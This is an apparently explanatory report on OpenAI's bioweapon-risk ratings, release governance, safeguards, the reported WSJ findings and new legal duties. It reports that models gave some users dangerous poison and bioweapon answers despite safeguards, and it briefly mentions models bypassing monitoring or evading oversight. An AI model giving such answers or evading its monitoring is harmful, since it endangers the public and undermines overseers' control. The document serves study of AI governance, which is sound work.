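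The best evidence that the ratings may be too high comes from a randomised laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a series of tasks that together resembled producing a virus. Some could use language models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those with models and 6.6% of those without. The trial ran in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI first treated a model as High.

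Those percentages are about four people in one group and five in the other. A trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, although the differences could have been due to chance. The result is hard to reconcile with a large benefit for typical novices, but it is consistent with a modest benefit, or with a large one for a few unusually capable people. OpenAI does not specify in its definition of High which of these would count.

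Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND later studied the participants' conversations. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so a lack of practical skill was not the only thing holding the novices back. It also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. If bad advice was a major cause of failure, novices using newer models might do better, and the trial is weak evidence about whether GPT-6.2 deserves its High rating. But better advice does not guarantee success in the lab, and no comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

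## Who decides on ratings and safeguards, and is OpenAI bound by them?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether to release a model and with what safeguards. An internal group advises on the decision, and the board can overrule it. Laws in California and the European Union now add some duties, mostly about how OpenAI assesses and reports risk, but OpenAI still decides how much risk is acceptable.

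### From test results to a release

The April 2025 framework applies to any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already covers the risk. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides unclear cases. Staff run the automated tests and send the SAG a Capabilities Report, which contains the results and anything that affects how to interpret them.

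The SAG can then find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as a laboratory study. OpenAI says the finding reflects test scores as well as "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This discretion let OpenAI treat ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence, but it could also let the SAG discount a high score if it doubted the test.

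If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG also reviews the Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways the model could lead to severe harm, the protection against each, how well that protection works and how much risk remains. The SAG can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. Its recommendations should be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

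Leadership, meaning the chief executive or his designee, makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". It can also decide without the SAG, which cannot "filibuster". Leadership controls the resources for the work and appoints the SAG's chair and members to one-year terms, so a member who objected too often could lose the seat within a year.

The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision. This is the only formal check above the chief executive, and the framework does not require the committee to approve a release in advance.

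Two provisions let competitors' behaviour affect which safeguards OpenAI requires. One lets OpenAI "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" after a rival releases a model with weaker safeguards, subject to conditions that include a public announcement. The other, which has no such conditions, has the SAG consider "the baseline risk from other deployments" (other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds) whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. If dangerous help were already available elsewhere, the SAG could perhaps accept weaker safeguards without a public announcement.

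### Who does the biological work now?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denied this on 18 August. A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026; ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026).

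The Financial Times and OpenAI describe a similar division of work but disagree about whether the people doing it still form a team. The Financial Times said that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin noted that nobody disputed this division of work and that the newspaper had not withdrawn its report. OpenAI did not name its biological and chemical lead in its statement.

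The formal procedure can continue either way, because the framework gives the decisions to the SAG and leadership. Constantin worried that no single team now sees the whole picture. This may matter little for biology alone, as long as the specialists keep their time and budget, but more when one danger affects another. For example, biological safeguards depend partly on monitoring, and OpenAI warns in the framework that a model able to bypass its monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk.

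### What a High rating switches on

A Safeguards Report can rest on refusals, monitoring or restricted access, or on some combination of them. OpenAI gives examples of each and says they are not a checklist:

- **Refusals.** OpenAI trains the model to turn down dangerous requests and to withstand attempts to get round this training. It may also remove dangerous material from the training data.
- **Monitoring.** Other AI models scan requests and answers, block some automatically and pass others to human reviewers. OpenAI can ban the accounts involved and may contact law enforcement.
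- **Vetted access.** OpenAI checks who its customers are, gives stronger capabilities only to those it trusts, and tries to stop banned users from returning under new names.

GPT-Rosalind-6 shows how one of these can partly replace another. It shares GPT-6 Astra's weights and High rating but refuses fewer requests. Only approved organisations can use it, so OpenAI can rely more on knowing its users. This helps scientists, because a vaccine laboratory may need answers that would be worrying in other hands. In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI also says it expects trusted life-science partners to produce evidence that will inform its safeguards. However, approving an organisation doesn't mean checking everyone who works there. A dishonest employee, or a thief with an employee's login, would also meet fewer refusals.

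### The Wall Street Journal investigation

The Wall Street Journal reported that these safeguards had failed for some users. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) dates the investigation to 25 July 2026. According to Pearl's *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (2026), the newspaper relied on current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, as well as policy advisers and weapons researchers.

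Hundreds of people had reportedly asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons since the summer of 2025. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* says that some received step-by-step answers which OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. Executives had reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. Antena 3's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary of the investigation, says that outside experts later reviewed the conversations and found some answers dangerously accurate.

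It is hard to tell from this how well the safeguards worked overall. Antena 3 describes the models as largely unrestricted, whereas Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model* says OpenAI's systems blocked most of the requests. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the queries concerned poisons, and many poisonings would cause far less harm than the Preparedness Framework covers. Accurate answers also do not prove uplift. Some of the conversations may have happened before OpenAI released GPT-5 with High safeguards in August 2025. Still, if the reviewers were right, refusals and automatic blocking did not stop every dangerous answer.

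OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell the authorities, and no US federal law required it to. According to Newsit's *Το ChatGPT μπορεί να δώσει οδηγίες για κατασκευή βιολογικών όπλων*, OpenAI told the Journal that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them extensively before release, and informs the authorities only when there is an immediate and credible risk to others. That policy seems hard to reconcile with a case described by Antena 3, in which a user received instructions for a poison and then said they intended to kill their parents. Antena 3 says OpenAI did not report this either. The company may have had reasons to doubt the threat, but none are public.

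The Journal also reported that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in the autumn of 2025, even though employees had kept finding problematic answers after its release. This conflicts with OpenAI's published system cards, in which the company still treats GPT-5 as High and does the same for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI's reported replies do not mention the change.

Both could be true if OpenAI lowered an internal assessment but left the public rating alone. The original High rating was a precaution, so staff might have concluded from later evidence that it was unnecessary. The newspaper's sources may also have meant some other internal label. The public evidence does not show which, if either, explanation is correct. In the framework, OpenAI promises information about results and safeguards for major releases, but no specific rule requires it to announce a lower rating for a model already in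 use.

### Does the framework demand anything?

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, argue that OpenAI's commitments are weaker than they look. They use affordance theory, which studies what an object lets or leads people to do, to examine what the framework requests, demands, encourages, allows or refuses. In the theory's terms, a "slow down" sign is a request because drivers can ignore it, while a locked gate is a refusal.

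One analysis of the framework concludes that it requests some evaluations but requires none. The analysis compares the framework with a list of 24 kinds of AI risk and finds that OpenAI prioritizes evaluating only a small minority of them. This criticism of coverage barely applies to biological and chemical weapons, which OpenAI does test for, although it now only researches nuclear and radiological threats.

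They argue in part that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". The same is true of any voluntary policy, however strict, so we can't use this argument to distinguish a company that reserves wide discretion from one that gives an outside body a veto. Their evidence about who holds power inside OpenAI is more useful because it rests on particular clauses.

Coggins and colleagues also say that the framework "encourages" OpenAI to release models with Medium capabilities, and give o1 as an example. "Allows" would be more accurate, because OpenAI's removal of the Medium label in 2025 did not add a reason to release such models. But their underlying point is sound, because a model's ability to help experts create known threats still triggers no safeguards under this category.

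Their most serious claim is that the chief executive can release even more dangerous models. The framework lets him reject the SAG's advice or decide without it, but it also requires High models to have sufficient safeguards before release. Releasing one with no safeguards would therefore break OpenAI's policy. He could, however, decide that modest safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, even if the SAG disagreed. The framework sets no limit on the remaining risk, so how far the rule restrains him depends on his own judgement or the board.

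Coggins and colleagues doubt that the board would act. They say that the chief executive, Sam Altman, co-leads the committee that oversees him, but he left it after their source, OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee's creation, was published. OpenAI said in September of that year that the committee would become independent. Their stronger example is that the board removed Altman in November 2023 and he returned within days.

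OpenAI's later conduct gives some support to both sides. The company has treated models as High when it could not prove that they were, which the text did not clearly require. But it did not make the expected update to the framework before confirming Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. The update was expected but not firmly promised, the kind of distinction Coggins and colleagues wanted readers to notice.

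### What the Californian and European rules add

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. California's act requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The European code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Coggins and colleagues wrote before the Frontier Governance Framework came out, so their conclusion does not cover it.

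OpenAI makes several commitments that a regulator could check. It must assess each covered model, record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and describe foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. It must publish material changes to the document, with reasons, within 30 days. If it finds it has not followed the document's European commitments, it must draw up a plan to correct the failure. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance with the Californian act, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance with the European code.

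The document contains much less about what must happen once a model becomes dangerous in biology or chemistry, as the table shows.

| Situation | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model can help novices create known threats (High, or Tier 2) | Security controls during development, and safeguards against misuse before outside release | No safeguards specific to this tier |
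| A model reaches the top level (Critical, or Tier 3) | Development stops until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard of protection | No rule specific to this tier |
| Too much risk remains | No release of a High model until its safeguards are sufficient | No release without further measures |
| A rival releases a comparable system without safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its requirements, on conditions | No equivalent clause |

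OpenAI's strictest promise, to halt development of a Critical model, therefore appears only in the voluntary framework. The legal document also applies mainly to OpenAI's released models. It covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model evading oversight, so an unreleased model with dangerous biological abilities seems to fall largely outside it.

The rule against releasing a model that poses too much risk covers CBRN threats, but OpenAI sets no figure for an acceptable level. A regulator could probably show that OpenAI had skipped an assessment or failed to record its reasons, but would find it much harder to show that the company had accepted too much risk. For detail on who approves releases, the document cites the part of the Preparedness Framework that gives the chief executive the final decision.

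OpenAI also writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This describes past practice and does not clearly oblige OpenAI to do the same again.

For models covered by the EU's AI Act, new reporting duties require OpenAI to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". Lowering a rating, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-5, would not obviously count, because it would presumably mean OpenAI now thought the model safer. A run of dangerous answers after release, like the one employees reportedly found with GPT-5, would be a stronger reason for an update.
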